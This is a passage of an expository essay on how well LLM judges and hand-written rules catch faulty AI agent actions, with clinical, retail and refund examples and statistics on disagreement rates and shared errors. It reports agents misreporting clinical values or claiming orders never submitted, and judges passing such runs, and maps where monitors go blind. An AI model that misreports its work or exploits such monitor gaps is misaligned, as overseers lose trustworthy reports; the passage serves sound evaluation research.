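Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, applied the paired design to agents that work with electronic health records. The agents look up test results and submit orders on a simulated hospital server. Ghafouri collected 193 correct runs and made 416 copies, each with one of eight kinds of error, then checked them with a set of rules and six openly available LLM judges. The table compares the rules with a majority vote of the six judges.

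| Injected fault | Runs | Caught by rules | Caught by majority of judges |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Test result ignored | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Required lab check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Clinical value misreported | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| Order reported but never submitted | 60 | 100% | 90% |
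| Wrong clinical code | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| All faults | 416 | 71% | 87% |

Flagging a run whenever either the rules or a majority of the judges flagged it caught 97% of the faults. Calculating the overlap shows that both caught about 61% of the faults, the rules alone 10%, and the judges alone 26%, while both missed about 3%.

Nearly all of the model-only flags come from wrong clinical codes and wrong units. For the wrong codes, the injector replaced a clinical code with another valid one, so the order was well formed but requested the wrong test, drug or referral. The rules didn't check for this, but a judge could compare the order with the task. Wrong units are similar, because a dose in milligrams instead of milliequivalents keeps the same number. Adding rules for both faults is possible and would turn many of these flags into agreements.

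The rule-only flags are harder to explain by information the judges lacked. Most were misreported values, where the agent's account contradicts a server result that the judges had received. Ghafouri reviewed 40 verdicts that had passed a run and found nine in which the judge acknowledged a contradiction with the health record but still called the run safe. All the faults that both the rules and the judges missed were also misreported values.

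A majority vote can hide serious failures by individual judges. One of the six judges, MedGemma, is a version of Google's Gemma 3 trained further on medical material. It missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges missed none. MedGemma also had lower paired discrimination than the general-purpose Gemma model of the same size.

The 71% and 87% do not show which method is more accurate overall, because the experiment could not fairly measure the rules' false alarms. Ghafouri accepted a run as correct only if it passed both the benchmark's grader and the rules, so the rules could not raise a false alarm on these runs. The judges flagged 6% of them on average. Where faults are rare, even a 6% rate can produce more false alarms than real catches. The same person designed both the rules and the list of faults, which makes several of the perfect scores in the table less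 surprising.

The benchmark's grader accepted 587 of the unaltered runs, and the rules flagged nine of those. In all nine, the agent was right not to place an order, but it had never retrieved the lab result that would justify that decision. A hospital might treat these flags as false alarms because the patients were unaffected, or as evidence of a real fault because the agent was right only by luck.

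Some evidence suggests that combining rules with an LLM checker also prevents errors, but it doesn't show how much each contributes. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) compared agents restricted only by access permissions with agents that also had rules and an LLM checker. The rate of high-severity errors was 5.0 to 7.3 percentage points lower in the second group, depending on which agent model the analysis left out. Replacing the checker with the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 lowered one agent's error rate by a further 2.1 points, but the interval ranges from a 10.0-point fall to a 5.9-point rise, so this could easily be chance.

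### What the judge receives

A judge may miss a fault because its input didn't show it, so the input is worth checking first. Ghafouri varied this input in stages. The results below are averages over the six judges, which were told to examine each step.

| Judge's input | Δ when the fault left the final answer unchanged | Δ when the fault changed the final answer | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
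| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Tool calls added | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Server's responses added | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Agent's reasoning added | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The first figure is close to zero because, when a fault leaves the judge's input unchanged, the judge receives the same text for the faulty run and the correct one, so its expected flag rate must be the same for both. A better model can't fix this. A judge that reads only final answers may still flag many faulty runs. In *trajectory-judge*, one such judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults of each type that left the reply unchanged, but its Δ on all of them was zero. Such flags would look like catches in a disagreement log.

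Adding the server's responses reduced false alarms the most, from 39% to 7%. Without those responses, a judge has nothing to compare a reported lab value with. Adding the agent's reasoning did not help overall and reduced Δ for misreported values by 0.18, perhaps because the reasoning sometimes repeats the wrong value as fact.

Missing evidence can also make a model flag good work. In one of Im's retail conversations, an LLM that checked changes before they went through rejected a legitimate order change five times, repeatedly objecting that nothing confirmed the order was pending. The software had cut off a tool result at character 800, and the order's status was at character 950.

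What a judge catches depends on its instructions as well as the evidence it sees. *trajectory-judge* gave the same 14-billion-parameter model every step but asked it only whether the reply was sound. On faults that left the reply unchanged, the model's Δ was 0.69, compared with 1.00 when it was told to check each step. With the narrower question, it still caught every refund of the wrong amount, but only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent had skipped reading the policy.

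### Missing a violation with the evidence in hand

An LLM judge can have both the rule and the evidence that an agent broke it, and still miss the violation. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a benchmark of 300 agent tasks, 86 of which include rules that forbid particular actions. In one task, an email asks the agent to notify "Manager Zhang", and the contact list contains three people named Zhang. The agent breaks a rule if it messages any of them without first asking which one is meant. Software checks for this by matching the rule against the agent's tool calls and the logs of the services it used.

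The LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, received the full transcript with every tool call and the grader's source code. Over more than 2,000 runs by five agent models, the rules found 27 safety violations, and the judge missed 12 of them. When Ye and colleagues added the complete service logs to the judge's input, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms on 50 clean runs, where it had previously raised none.

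The transcripts in *Claw-Eval* already contained the tool calls, so the logs probably added little, and this result need not conflict with Ghafouri's finding that more evidence helps a great deal. The judge could not reliably apply the rule to a long record, and a few lines of code do that better than a model reading the same material. The judge did better on failures to recover from service errors, which usually leave a visible error code in the conversation. It missed 15 of 118.

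Two reviewers examined all 27 of these misses without knowing whether the rules or the judge had flagged each case. Their final labels agreed with the rules on all 12 safety cases and 13 of the 15 recovery cases. The safety result was similar in a larger comparison with 14 agent models, where the judge missed 37 of 96 violations.

The experiment counts only violations that the rules flagged, so neither the 27 nor the 96 can include a violation that the judge alone would have caught. The figures estimate how often a judge misses what these rules catch, but the experiment provides no estimate of the reverse. The rules also drew on the task designers' knowledge of where each task's traps were, while an operator writing rules for live traffic has to guess where they will be.

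### Exceptions to exceptions

Policies often contain exceptions to exceptions, and code has an advantage there too. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) compares LLMs with a rule engine on questions of eligibility and insurance cover. All three authors work at Aethis, which is deploying the engine, so they have an interest in the result. The test cases are structured descriptions of applicants and claims rather than agent runs, but a judge checking an agent against a policy has to do the same reasoning.

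One set of cases uses an invented law on spacecraft crews. An applicant needs 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence (*A*). People aged 60 or over are exempt (*B*), unless the mission is orbital (*C*). Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt regardless (*D*). An applicant therefore meets the requirement if

*A* or *D* or (*B* and not *C*).

A 25-year-old with 1,500 hours and no licence qualifies through *D*. Claude Opus 4.6 got this case right in one of three attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. In March 2026, Opus got 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases right and rejected qualified applicants in the other seven. Simpson and colleagues reran each of those seven cases ten times and got no correct answers, so a majority vote over repeated runs would not have helped.

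A prompt that told the model to consider each exemption separately reduced wrongful rejections from seven to four but added 20 wrongful acceptances. The policy text in Im's experiment had a comparable effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, but in the opposite direction. In both cases, the extra guidance mostly shifted the balance between flags and passes, and total errors rose.

The rule engine scored 100%, but the answer key came from its own rules, so the score shows only that it applied them consistently. Better evidence comes from LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks by other researchers. On 949 LegalBench cases, the engine was more accurate than each of three leading models. However, Simpson and colleagues chose the nine tasks these cases came from, and some of the largest gaps in accuracy depended on the prompt format.

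The advantage on the original cases also shrank quickly. By April, Opus 4.6 got 67 of the 68 spacecraft cases right under the same model name, and several models had reached 100% on the insurance cases. On 20 harder insurance cases, four LLM configurations scored between 18 and 20. Where a policy has several layers of exceptions, an operator can still expect the rules to flag some cases that the model doesn't, but probably not many with a current model.

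### Rules that reject good work

Most of these experiments start from errors and measure how many each evaluator caught, which favours strict evaluators. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), by Lù and colleagues, also tests whether evaluators recognise success. As Im describes it, it collected expert labels for 1,302 runs by agents that use websites and compared them with 12 LLM judges and the original benchmarks' rule-based scoring. The rule-based scoring under-reported the agents' success.

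A web agent might reach the right page by an unexpected route, or give the right answer in different words. If a rule flags such a run, the LLM judge may well be right to pass it.

In Im's data, a stricter rule caught more errors but also rejected more correct work. The benchmark's scoring is also a deterministic comparison, but it checks the content of the database as well as whether a change occurred. It caught 40 of the 53 wrong decisions and failed nine of the 55 entirely correct conversations, while the one-bit rule caught 24 and failed two. A rule-only flag from the one-bit rule is therefore better evidence of a real error.

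### What each kind of flag tends to mark

When a rule flags a run that the judge passed, the agent has most often made a specific error, such as changing a record it should have left alone, skipping a required check, claiming to have placed an order that does not exist, or reporting a number that contradicts its source. A polite and plausible reply can hide any of these errors. The judge may have lacked the evidence, or it may have read the evidence and passed the run anyway. The other main explanation is that the rule is too strict, which is more likely when it prescribes in detail how the agent should work.

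Model-only flags more often point to something that nobody wrote a rule for. Some of these gaps are easy to fix, like the missing check on clinical codes. Others involve a question that code can't settle well. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) gives the example of a regulation under which it matters whether a conflict is "material". A coded check that only looks for a mention of a conflict will pass every disclosure that contains one, while a judge that considers what the disclosure means may flag some of them. But not every model-only flag reveals a gap in the rules, as the 40 correct conversations flagged by GPT-5.6 Sol show. The judge may be too strict or have lost part of its input.

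Many policy clauses mix factual conditions with questions of judgment. *Not Self-Decidable* describes breaking each rule into conditions and sending each one to either code or a judge. A single rule can then produce flags from both, for different reasons. The rule works only if every condition goes to the right place. If each choice is right 95% of the time and the choices are independent, a rule with ten conditions will have them all sent to the right place only about 60% of the time.

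The proportions will also differ on live traffic, because the faults agents make on their own differ in frequency and form from those researchers inject. *trajectory-judge* includes a small check on this, with 60 runs in which a real model drove the refund agent. The eight rules flagged 13 runs, all because the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of those 13, although it had caught 44 of the 50 early stops that the researcher had injected. In the seven it missed, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and wrote a reply that read as if the matter were resolved. The judge also flagged four runs that the rules had passed, each with a repeated tool call. The same model drove the agent and judged it, so another judge might have caught more, but the seven runs that only the rules flagged fit the pattern of a plausible reply hiding a missing action.

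## What the disagreement rate says about error rates

The researchers in these experiments had an answer key, so they could count the errors made by the rules and by the model. The operator of the refund desk has only a log and a disagreement rate of 4%, which limits the two error rates only loosely. Narrowing the possible range requires further assumptions or some labelled cases.

### How errors add up to disagreements

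When there are only two possible verdicts, the rule and the LLM judge disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other is wrong. Let *e*₁ be the rule's error rate, *e*₂ the judge's error rate, and *s* the share of cases on which both are wrong. The rule alone is wrong on *e*₁ − *s* of the cases, and the judge alone on *e*₂ − *s*. The disagreement rate *d* is the sum of the two:

*d* = *e*₁ + *e*₂ − 2*s*.

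*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) derives the same equation for the agreement rate, 1 − *d*. The equation holds for any pair of classifiers, whether hand-written or trained.

In the refund example, the rule raises 210 false alarms and misses 105 violations, so it makes 315 errors in 10,000 refunds, or 3.15%. The judge raises 115 false alarms and misses 110 violations, which makes 225 errors, or 2.25%. Both are wrong on 70 refunds, or 0.7%. The equation gives 3.15 + 2.25 − 2(0.7) = 4.0%, which matches the disagreement rate in the example. The equation would not hold if the judge could also refer a refund to a person, because with three verdicts the rule and the judge can both be wrong and still disagree.

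The two error rates sum to at least *d*, because *s* cannot be negative. At a disagreement rate of 4%, at least one side must therefore be wrong on 2% of refunds or more. The error rates also differ by at most *d*, because their difference equals (*e*₁ − *s*) − (*e*₂ − *s*), and two non-negative numbers that sum to *d* cannot differ by more than *d*. In the example, the error rates sum to 5.4% and differ by 0.9 percentage points.

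The disagreement rate gives no useful upper bound on the error rate of either side. If both sides were wrong on all 9,600 refunds on which they agree, the disagreement rate would still be 4%. Madani, Pennock and Flake make the same point in *Co-Validation* (2004) about models that one learning method produces from different training data. If those models all give the same constant answer, their disagreement rate is zero, however often that answer is wrong. The paper does derive a minimum for the method's average error, (1 − √(1 − 2*d*)) / 2, where *d* is the disagreement rate. When *d* is 4%, the minimum is 2.04%.

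A rule can realistically fail by giving the same answer every time, and this can lower both the disagreement rate and the rule's own error rate. Suppose a software change makes the refund rule pass everything. It now disagrees with the judge only on the judge's 250 flags, so the disagreement rate falls from 4% to 2.5%. The rule now misses all 245 violations, but it no longer raises 210 false alarms, so its error rate falls from 3.15% to 2.45%.

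For this reason, it helps to count misses and false alarms separately. The equation holds for both violations and acceptable refunds. Among the 245 violations, the rule misses 105, the judge misses 110 and both miss 60, which gives 105 + 110 − 120 = 95 disagreements. Among the acceptable refunds, the false alarms give 210 + 115 − 20 = 305 disagreements. The rule and the judge each miss more than 40% of the violations, even though their overall error rates are only 2% or 3%.

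For some pairs of models, the disagreement rate is a usable estimate of the error rate. Jiang and Baek (2022) explain in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement* that the disagreement between two networks could in principle be anything from zero to twice their error rate. But when researchers train the same network twice on the same data with different random seeds, the disagreement rate is remarkably close to the error rate. By the equation above, the two networks therefore share about half of their errors. Nothing suggests that a rule and an LLM judge would share the same proportion. At the refund desk, the shared errors are 22% of the rule's errors and 31% of the judge's, and the disagreement rate is higher than either error rate.

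Treating every disagreement as an error by the judge assumes that the rule is always right. The resulting count of 400 includes 245 refunds on which only the rule was wrong and omits 70 on which both were wrong, so the judge actually made 400 − 245 + 70 = 225 errors. In *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) are mainly concerned with the omitted errors. They compare a model with a second "check" model and note that the accuracy estimate is too high when the check model repeats the first one's mistakes.

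### Why 96% agreement can be weak agreement

The rule and the judge agree on 96% of refunds, but both pass nearly everything, so they would agree on most refunds even if their flags had nothing to do with each other. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

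The rule flags 3.5% of refunds and the judge 2.5%. If they flagged at random at those rates, both would flag 0.035 × 0.025 = 0.09% of refunds and both would pass 0.965 × 0.975 = 94.09%. Chance agreement is therefore about 94.2%, and

κ = (0.96 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942) ≈ 0.31.

Random flagging would produce about 582 disagreements a day. The actual 400 is 31% fewer, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.31. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa is low here because both sides flag only 100 of the 500 refunds that at least one side flags.

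Kappa depends heavily on how common flags are. If each side flagged half of all refunds and they still disagreed on 4%, kappa would be 0.92. Operators should therefore be careful when comparing kappa between a month with few flags and a month with many, or between two departments.

A higher kappa is not evidence of better verdicts either. If the judge copied the rule's verdict in half of the disagreements, as in the earlier calculation, kappa would rise from 0.31 to 0.68, but the company would make more wrong decisions.

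### Two explanations for one log

The log is not even enough to determine which side is more accurate, because both explanations in this table produce the same four counts of flags and passes as the refund example.

| | Explanation A | Explanation B | Truth in the example |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violations | 875 | 96 | 245 |
| Share the rule catches | 40% | 100% | 57% |
| Share the judge catches | 29% | 100% | 55% |
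| False alarms by the rule | 0 | 254 | 210 |
| False alarms by the judge | 0 | 154 | 115 |
| Rule's error rate | 5.25% | 2.54% | 3.15% |
| Judge's error rate | 6.25% | 1.54% | 2.25% |

In explanation A, every flag is correct, but the rule and the judge both miss the same 375 violations. In explanation B, neither misses any violations, and most flags are false alarms. The rule is more accurate in A, and the judge is more accurate in B. More data would not help, because a year of refunds in the same proportions would fit both explanations equally well.

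There are five unknowns: the share of refunds that are violations, and a miss rate and a false alarm rate for both the rules and the model. The log has four counts, but they must add up to the total, so only three are free to vary, which is too few to determine all five unknowns.

Both explanations already include a simplifying assumption, conditional independence. It means that once we know whether a refund is a violation, one side's verdict gives no further information about the other's. Slote and Lee (2024), in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, write out the four shares under this assumption. If θ is the share of violations, α₁ and α₂ are the false alarm rates, and β₁ and β₂ are the miss rates, the share that both sides flag is

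θ(1 − β₁)(1 − β₂) + (1 − θ)α₁α₂.

The other three shares have the same form. Without conditional independence, the model has two more unknowns, which brings the total to seven. One describes how the verdicts are correlated for violations, and the other does the same for acceptable refunds.

### When disagreement does limit the error rate

Conditional independence gives one useful result even with a single pair of judges. Suppose the rule misses a share *b*₁ of the violations and the judge misses *b*₂. Under conditional independence they disagree on

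*b*₁ + *b*₂ − 2*b*₁*b*₂ = *b*₁ + *b*₂(1 − 2*b*₁)

of the violations. If the rule misses at most half of them, the last term is not negative, so the disagreement rate on violations is at least as high as the rule's miss rate. The same argument works for the judge, and for false alarms on acceptable refunds. If neither side is wrong more than half the time in either group, the overall disagreement rate is an upper bound on both error rates.

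Nobody can check those miss rates without labels. *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* (Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, 2001) proves that, under two conditions, the disagreement rate between two classifiers limits the error rate. In co-training, the classifiers look at different parts of each example, such as a phrase and its surrounding text, and learn from each other's output. The theorem assumes that the two parts are conditionally independent given the right answer. It also requires that whenever one classifier gives a particular answer, the other gives the same answer more than half the time, with a margin for sampling error. Unlabelled data is enough to check this second condition. The classifiers may abstain, and the theorem counts errors only where they answer, so it suits a rule that can return "does not apply".

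The refund desk fails the second condition. When the judge passes a refund, the rule nearly always passes it too, but the rule flags only 100 of the 250 refunds that the judge flags. Under Explanation A, the verdicts are conditionally independent, but the rule misses 60% of the violations and the judge misses 71%, and both error rates are above the 4% disagreement rate. In the example itself, both error rates happen to be below 4%, but the operator cannot tell this from the log.

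Violations are rare here, and the rules and the model flag mostly different refunds. This explains both the low kappa and the failed co-training condition. The pattern is probably common in monitoring, so I don't expect the theorem to cover many real comparisons of this kind.

### Adding a second group of cases

In 1980 the statisticians Hui and Walter, working on medical tests for which no perfect reference test exists, found a way to match the number of unknowns to the number of observations. If each of two tests has the same accuracy in two populations, and the disease is more common in one of them, the second population adds three observed quantities but only one unknown, its own disease rate, which makes six of each. Slote and Lee apply the method to classifiers and suggest that separate data centres or regions could serve as the populations.

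Suppose half of the company's refunds are for electronics and half for clothing, and the 10,000 refunds divide like this.

| Verdicts | Electronics | Clothing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both flag | 77 | 23 |
| Rule-only flag | 138 | 112 |
| Model-only flag | 88 | 62 |
| Both pass | 4,697 | 4,803 |

If the rule and the judge are equally accurate in both departments, the columns can differ only because violations are more common in one of them. Electronics has 54 more refunds flagged by both, but only 26 more flagged by the rule alone and 26 more flagged by the judge alone. Solving the six equations gives about 175 violations in electronics and 50 in clothing, of which the rule catches 66% and the judge 65%.

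These figures are well defined but wrong. I built the table from the original example, with 196 violations in electronics and 49 in clothing, of which the rule catches 57% and the judge 55%. The method assumes conditional independence, but each side is more likely than average to miss a violation that the other missed. Both sides miss 60 violations, compared with about 47 if their misses were independent. The method cannot represent this excess, so it overestimates how well both sides perform and estimates that they jointly miss only 26 violations.

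The estimate is still better than the common shortcut of treating one side as always correct. Taking the rule's 350 flags as the truth would give the judge a catch rate of 100 in 350, or 29%, which is much further from 55%. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (2023) likewise reports that, in simulations, wrongly assuming conditional independence biased the estimates, but treating an imperfect test as perfect was much worse.

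Two tests and two populations don't provide enough observations to estimate an extra term for dependence. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, describe the usual solutions. An analyst can add more tests or populations, fix one of the unknowns (for example, by assuming that one test never raises a false alarm), or supply prior estimates of some of them. The last two work only if the analyst has good grounds for the figures.

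Slote and Lee suggest checking conditional independence with a goodness-of-fit test on the table of verdicts. I doubt this can work for a single table. Two competent checks will show a strong association there anyway because both respond to real violations, and the test cannot distinguish an association with that cause from one caused by a tendency to make the same mistakes.

The other assumptions can fail too. Lewis and Torgerson stress that a test's accuracy depends on the population, and a judge may well find it easier to assess a complaint about a broken phone than one about the fit of a coat. They also warn that the method can perform very poorly when the populations have similar disease rates. The method also needs a lot of data. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* reports simulations for a cattle tuberculosis test in which 50,000 samples from two populations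 were enough to estimate a catch rate of 70% to within about 5 percentage points. The refund company would need five days to collect that many cases, and neither the model nor the policy could change during that time.

### Adding more judges

Adding a third judge also provides as many free counts as unknowns. Three two-way verdicts can combine in eight ways, which gives seven free counts, and the seven unknowns are the violation rate and two error rates for each judge. According to *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland*, Hui and Walter's approach with *R* tests needs at least *R* / (2^(*R*−1) − 1) populations, which is two for two tests and one for three.

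Dawid and Skene proposed a method for several judges in 1979. It starts with a guess at the right answer for each case, such as the majority verdict, and estimates each judge's error rates against those guesses. It then revises the guesses, giving more weight to the judges that seem more reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014) point out in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* that the procedure is only guaranteed to find a solution that no small adjustment improves, so it may miss a better one.

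Jaffe and colleagues use a spectral method instead, which works from the covariances between judges, a measure of how far their verdicts rise and fall together. If the judges are conditionally independent, two of them can vary together only because both respond to the truth. The covariance between judges *i* and *j* is then a product *v*ᵢ*v*ⱼ, where each *v* grows with that judge's accuracy, averaged over violations and acceptable cases. With three judges there are three such products, and

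*v*₁² = (covariance of 1 and 2) × (covariance of 1 and 3) / (covariance of 2 and 3).

Two judges give only one covariance, a product that depends on both judges' accuracy, so it can't show how accurate each one is. Covariances alone also can't separate misses from false alarms, so the method also estimates how common violations are, for instance from how the verdicts of three judges at a time vary together.

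The sign of each *v* is still undetermined, because a square has two roots. The verdicts would be the same if every true answer were reversed and every judge were wrong wherever it now seems right. Jaffe and colleagues choose the signs by assuming that most of the judges are better than random.

The 2014 paper by Platanios and colleagues solves the three-judge case from agreement rates alone, but it requires errors to be independent across all cases. This is a stronger assumption than conditional independence, which requires errors to be independent only within violations and within acceptable cases. In the refund example, error rates of 3.15% and 2.25% would produce about 7 shared errors a day under the stronger assumption. Conditional independence predicts about 50, because both sides make far more errors on violations than on acceptable refunds, and the actual number is 70.

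Platanios and colleagues do not expect independence to hold in most applications. Without independence, *N* judges give 2^*N* − *N* − 1 equations and 2^*N* − 1 unknowns, so there are always *N* more unknowns than equations, however many judges are added. Their method picks the solution in which errors are as close to independent as the agreement rates allow. On two real datasets, the estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracies. That is impressive for a method that uses no labels, but of little use to a company that wants to distinguish an error rate of 2% from one of 4%.

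Logical constraints also provide information about error rates. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017), a later paper with the same main title, studied classifiers that sort noun phrases into categories such as "city" and "animal". Nothing is both, so if one classifier calls a phrase a city and another calls it an animal, at least one is wrong. Refunds have similar constraints. If a judge finds both that a parcel never arrived and that the customer sent the item back worn, at least one finding is wrong.

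On two sets of categories with such constraints, the method's error-rate estimates were 34% and 38% closer to the truth than those of the best competing method. Label-free methods can perform unevenly, according to the same paper. On one dataset without constraints, the Dawid and Skene method's estimation error was 15 times that of treating the majority verdict as correct. On another, it did better than the majority. An operator without labels would not know which case applied.

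For the refund company, the obvious third judge is another LLM. It would probably share more mistakes with the first LLM than with the rule, which is the kind of dependence these methods handle worst.

### Estimating the violations that both sides passed

If the company adjudicates every refund that either side flagged, it can estimate how many violations both sides missed. The method is capture-recapture, which biologists use to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later make a second catch. If a third of the second catch carries a mark, the first catch probably contained about a third of the fish in the lake.

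Here the rule and the judge are the two catches. The rule catches 140 violations, the judge catches 135, and 90 are in both groups. The rule therefore caught 90 of the judge's 135, or two thirds. If it catches two thirds of all violations, the total is

140 × 135 / 90 = 210.

The two sides together found 50 + 45 + 90 = 185 violations, so the estimate implies 25 hidden ones. There are actually 245 violations, of which 60 are hidden.

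The estimate is too low because the formula applies a 67% catch rate for the rule to all violations. The rule catches 67% of the violations that the judge catches, but only 50 of the 110 that the judge misses, or 45%, because some violations are easier for both to spot. Capture-recapture underestimates the total whenever catches are positively correlated in this way, so its result is best read as a minimum.

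Dependence in the opposite direction makes the estimate too high. Suppose the rule and the judge still caught the same numbers of violations but specialised in different kinds, so that they both caught only 60 of them. The formula would give 140 × 135 / 60 = 315. Ghafouri's clinical experiment had some of this specialisation, since the judges caught all the wrong clinical codes and the rules caught none. For those results, the formula gives about 18 faults missed by both the rules and the majority of judges, but the actual number was about 13.

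The adjudication step is essential because without it, the company would have to use all the flags and would estimate 350 × 250 / 100 = 875 violations. This is explanation A again, because it assumes that none of the flags is a false alarm.

### What labelled cases add

Every method so far replaces missing labels with an assumption about how errors occur together. We can confirm that assumption with labelled cases but not from the log, and labelled cases don't all provide the same information.

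Adjudicating the 400 disagreements would show that only the rule was wrong on 245 of them and only the judge on 155. The rule therefore makes 90 more errors than the judge, and its overall error rate is 0.9 percentage points higher, because shared errors add equally to both totals. The company can learn which side makes fewer errors without labelling any cases on which they agree, but to learn how many errors each side makes, it would also need to know *s*.

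Measuring *s* requires labelling cases where the rules and the model agree. The 100 refunds that both flagged are quick to review, and doing so would reveal the 10 shared false alarms. The 9,500 that both passed are harder, because fewer than one in 150 is a violation. If reviewers check 300 of them at random and find no violations, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%, or 95 hidden violations a day.

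Adding many unlabelled cases to a few labelled ones can make performance estimates more accurate. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) used 20 to 100 labelled examples and 1,000 unlabelled ones to estimate the performance of several classifiers. The estimates had about a fifth of the error of those made from the labelled examples alone. The method uses probability scores, and a rule that only flags or passes cases does not produce them, so the company could not apply the method to this pair unchanged. The method also assumes that the labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same distribution, which would not be true if the only labelled examples were adjudicated disagreements.

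## Errors that both sides make and agreement hides

A disagreement log doesn't point reviewers to the errors that both sides make. At the refund desk, both sides miss 60 of the 245 violations, or 24.5%. If the rule's 105 misses and the judge's 110 were independent, both would miss about 47, or 19.2%. Engineers found the same kind of excess in shared errors in software in the 1980s, and researchers have since measured it among LLMs. There is less evidence on pairing an LLM with a hand-written rule, and the results are mixed.

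### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random test cases. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already passed several million tests.

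Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such inputs, a tenth as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Programs from different universities failed together, so a shared classroom does not explain the shared failures. One program from the University of Virginia failed 71 times, and the same two programs from the University of California, Irvine, failed every time it did. If the programs had returned only a yes or a no, comparing the Virginia program with either Irvine program would have exposed none of its failures.

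Some of the programmers independently made the same mistake. A program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and these programmers forgot the 180-degree case. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Similarly, a programmer's refund rule and a language model applying the same policy could both fail to account for an exchanged item having two purchase dates.

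Using extra versions still prevented most failures. The average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, while a majority vote among three programs failed on an average of 0.004%. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about 0.0001% of inputs, so the actual rate was about 40 times higher than independence predicts.

### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis, who helped propose N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson quote the objections and answer them one at a time in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

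The critics blamed casual student programming and inadequate testing. But in one of their own experiments, the average program failed on 27% of inputs, compared with 0.07% in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Knight and Leveson concede that the comparison may be unfair, because the critics may have chosen difficult inputs.

The critics also pointed to a later experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which six teams produced 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson reply that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because two different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of two programs, can cause failures on the same input. The Los Angeles researchers published no test of whether failures were independent. The experiment's 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ.

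Another objection was that a vote goes wrong only if the failing programs return the same wrong answer, because the system can at least detect a problem when their answers differ. Knight and Leveson answer that a system which cannot produce a result has also failed. The objection does not apply to a rule and an LLM judge that can only flag or pass, because two wrong verdicts on the same case are always identical.

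The best evidence against the critics is a replication led by NASA. Researchers, including one of the critics, John Kelly, ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs. The programs were developed with a method close to the one the critics recommended, but their failures were again not independent. Better development might still reduce the number of shared failures, but the critics had no data to show that it does.

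### Why the same cases defeat both sides

In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained how programs can fail together even when their authors have had no contact. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a program fails on input *x*, if we pick the program at random from all those that people might write for the task. Two separately written programs then both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this is

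E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the product expected if failures were independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is positive unless every input is equally hard. Separate development therefore produces independent failures only if difficulty is uniform.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs developed by different methods, each with its own difficulty function. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average failure rates, the probability that both fail is

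*p*₁*p*₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂).

When the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance in difficulty is negative, and the two fail together less often than independence predicts. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004) point out in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* that if difficulty does not vary at all for one method, the two fail independently, however much it varies for the other.

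In theory, an LLM shares fewer errors with a rule than with a second LLM. A persuasive message makes a late refund harder for the LLM to catch, but it doesn't affect a rule that subtracts two dates.

The model can explain all the extra shared misses at the refund desk. Suppose 140 of the violations are plain and 105 are disguised, perhaps because the customer entered misleading details. Suppose also that the rule and the judge miss cases independently within each kind.

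| | Plain | Disguised | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violations | 140 | 105 | 245 |
| Missed by the rule | 35 | 70 | 105 |
| Missed by the judge | 32 | 78 | 110 |
| Missed by both | 8 | 52 | 60 |

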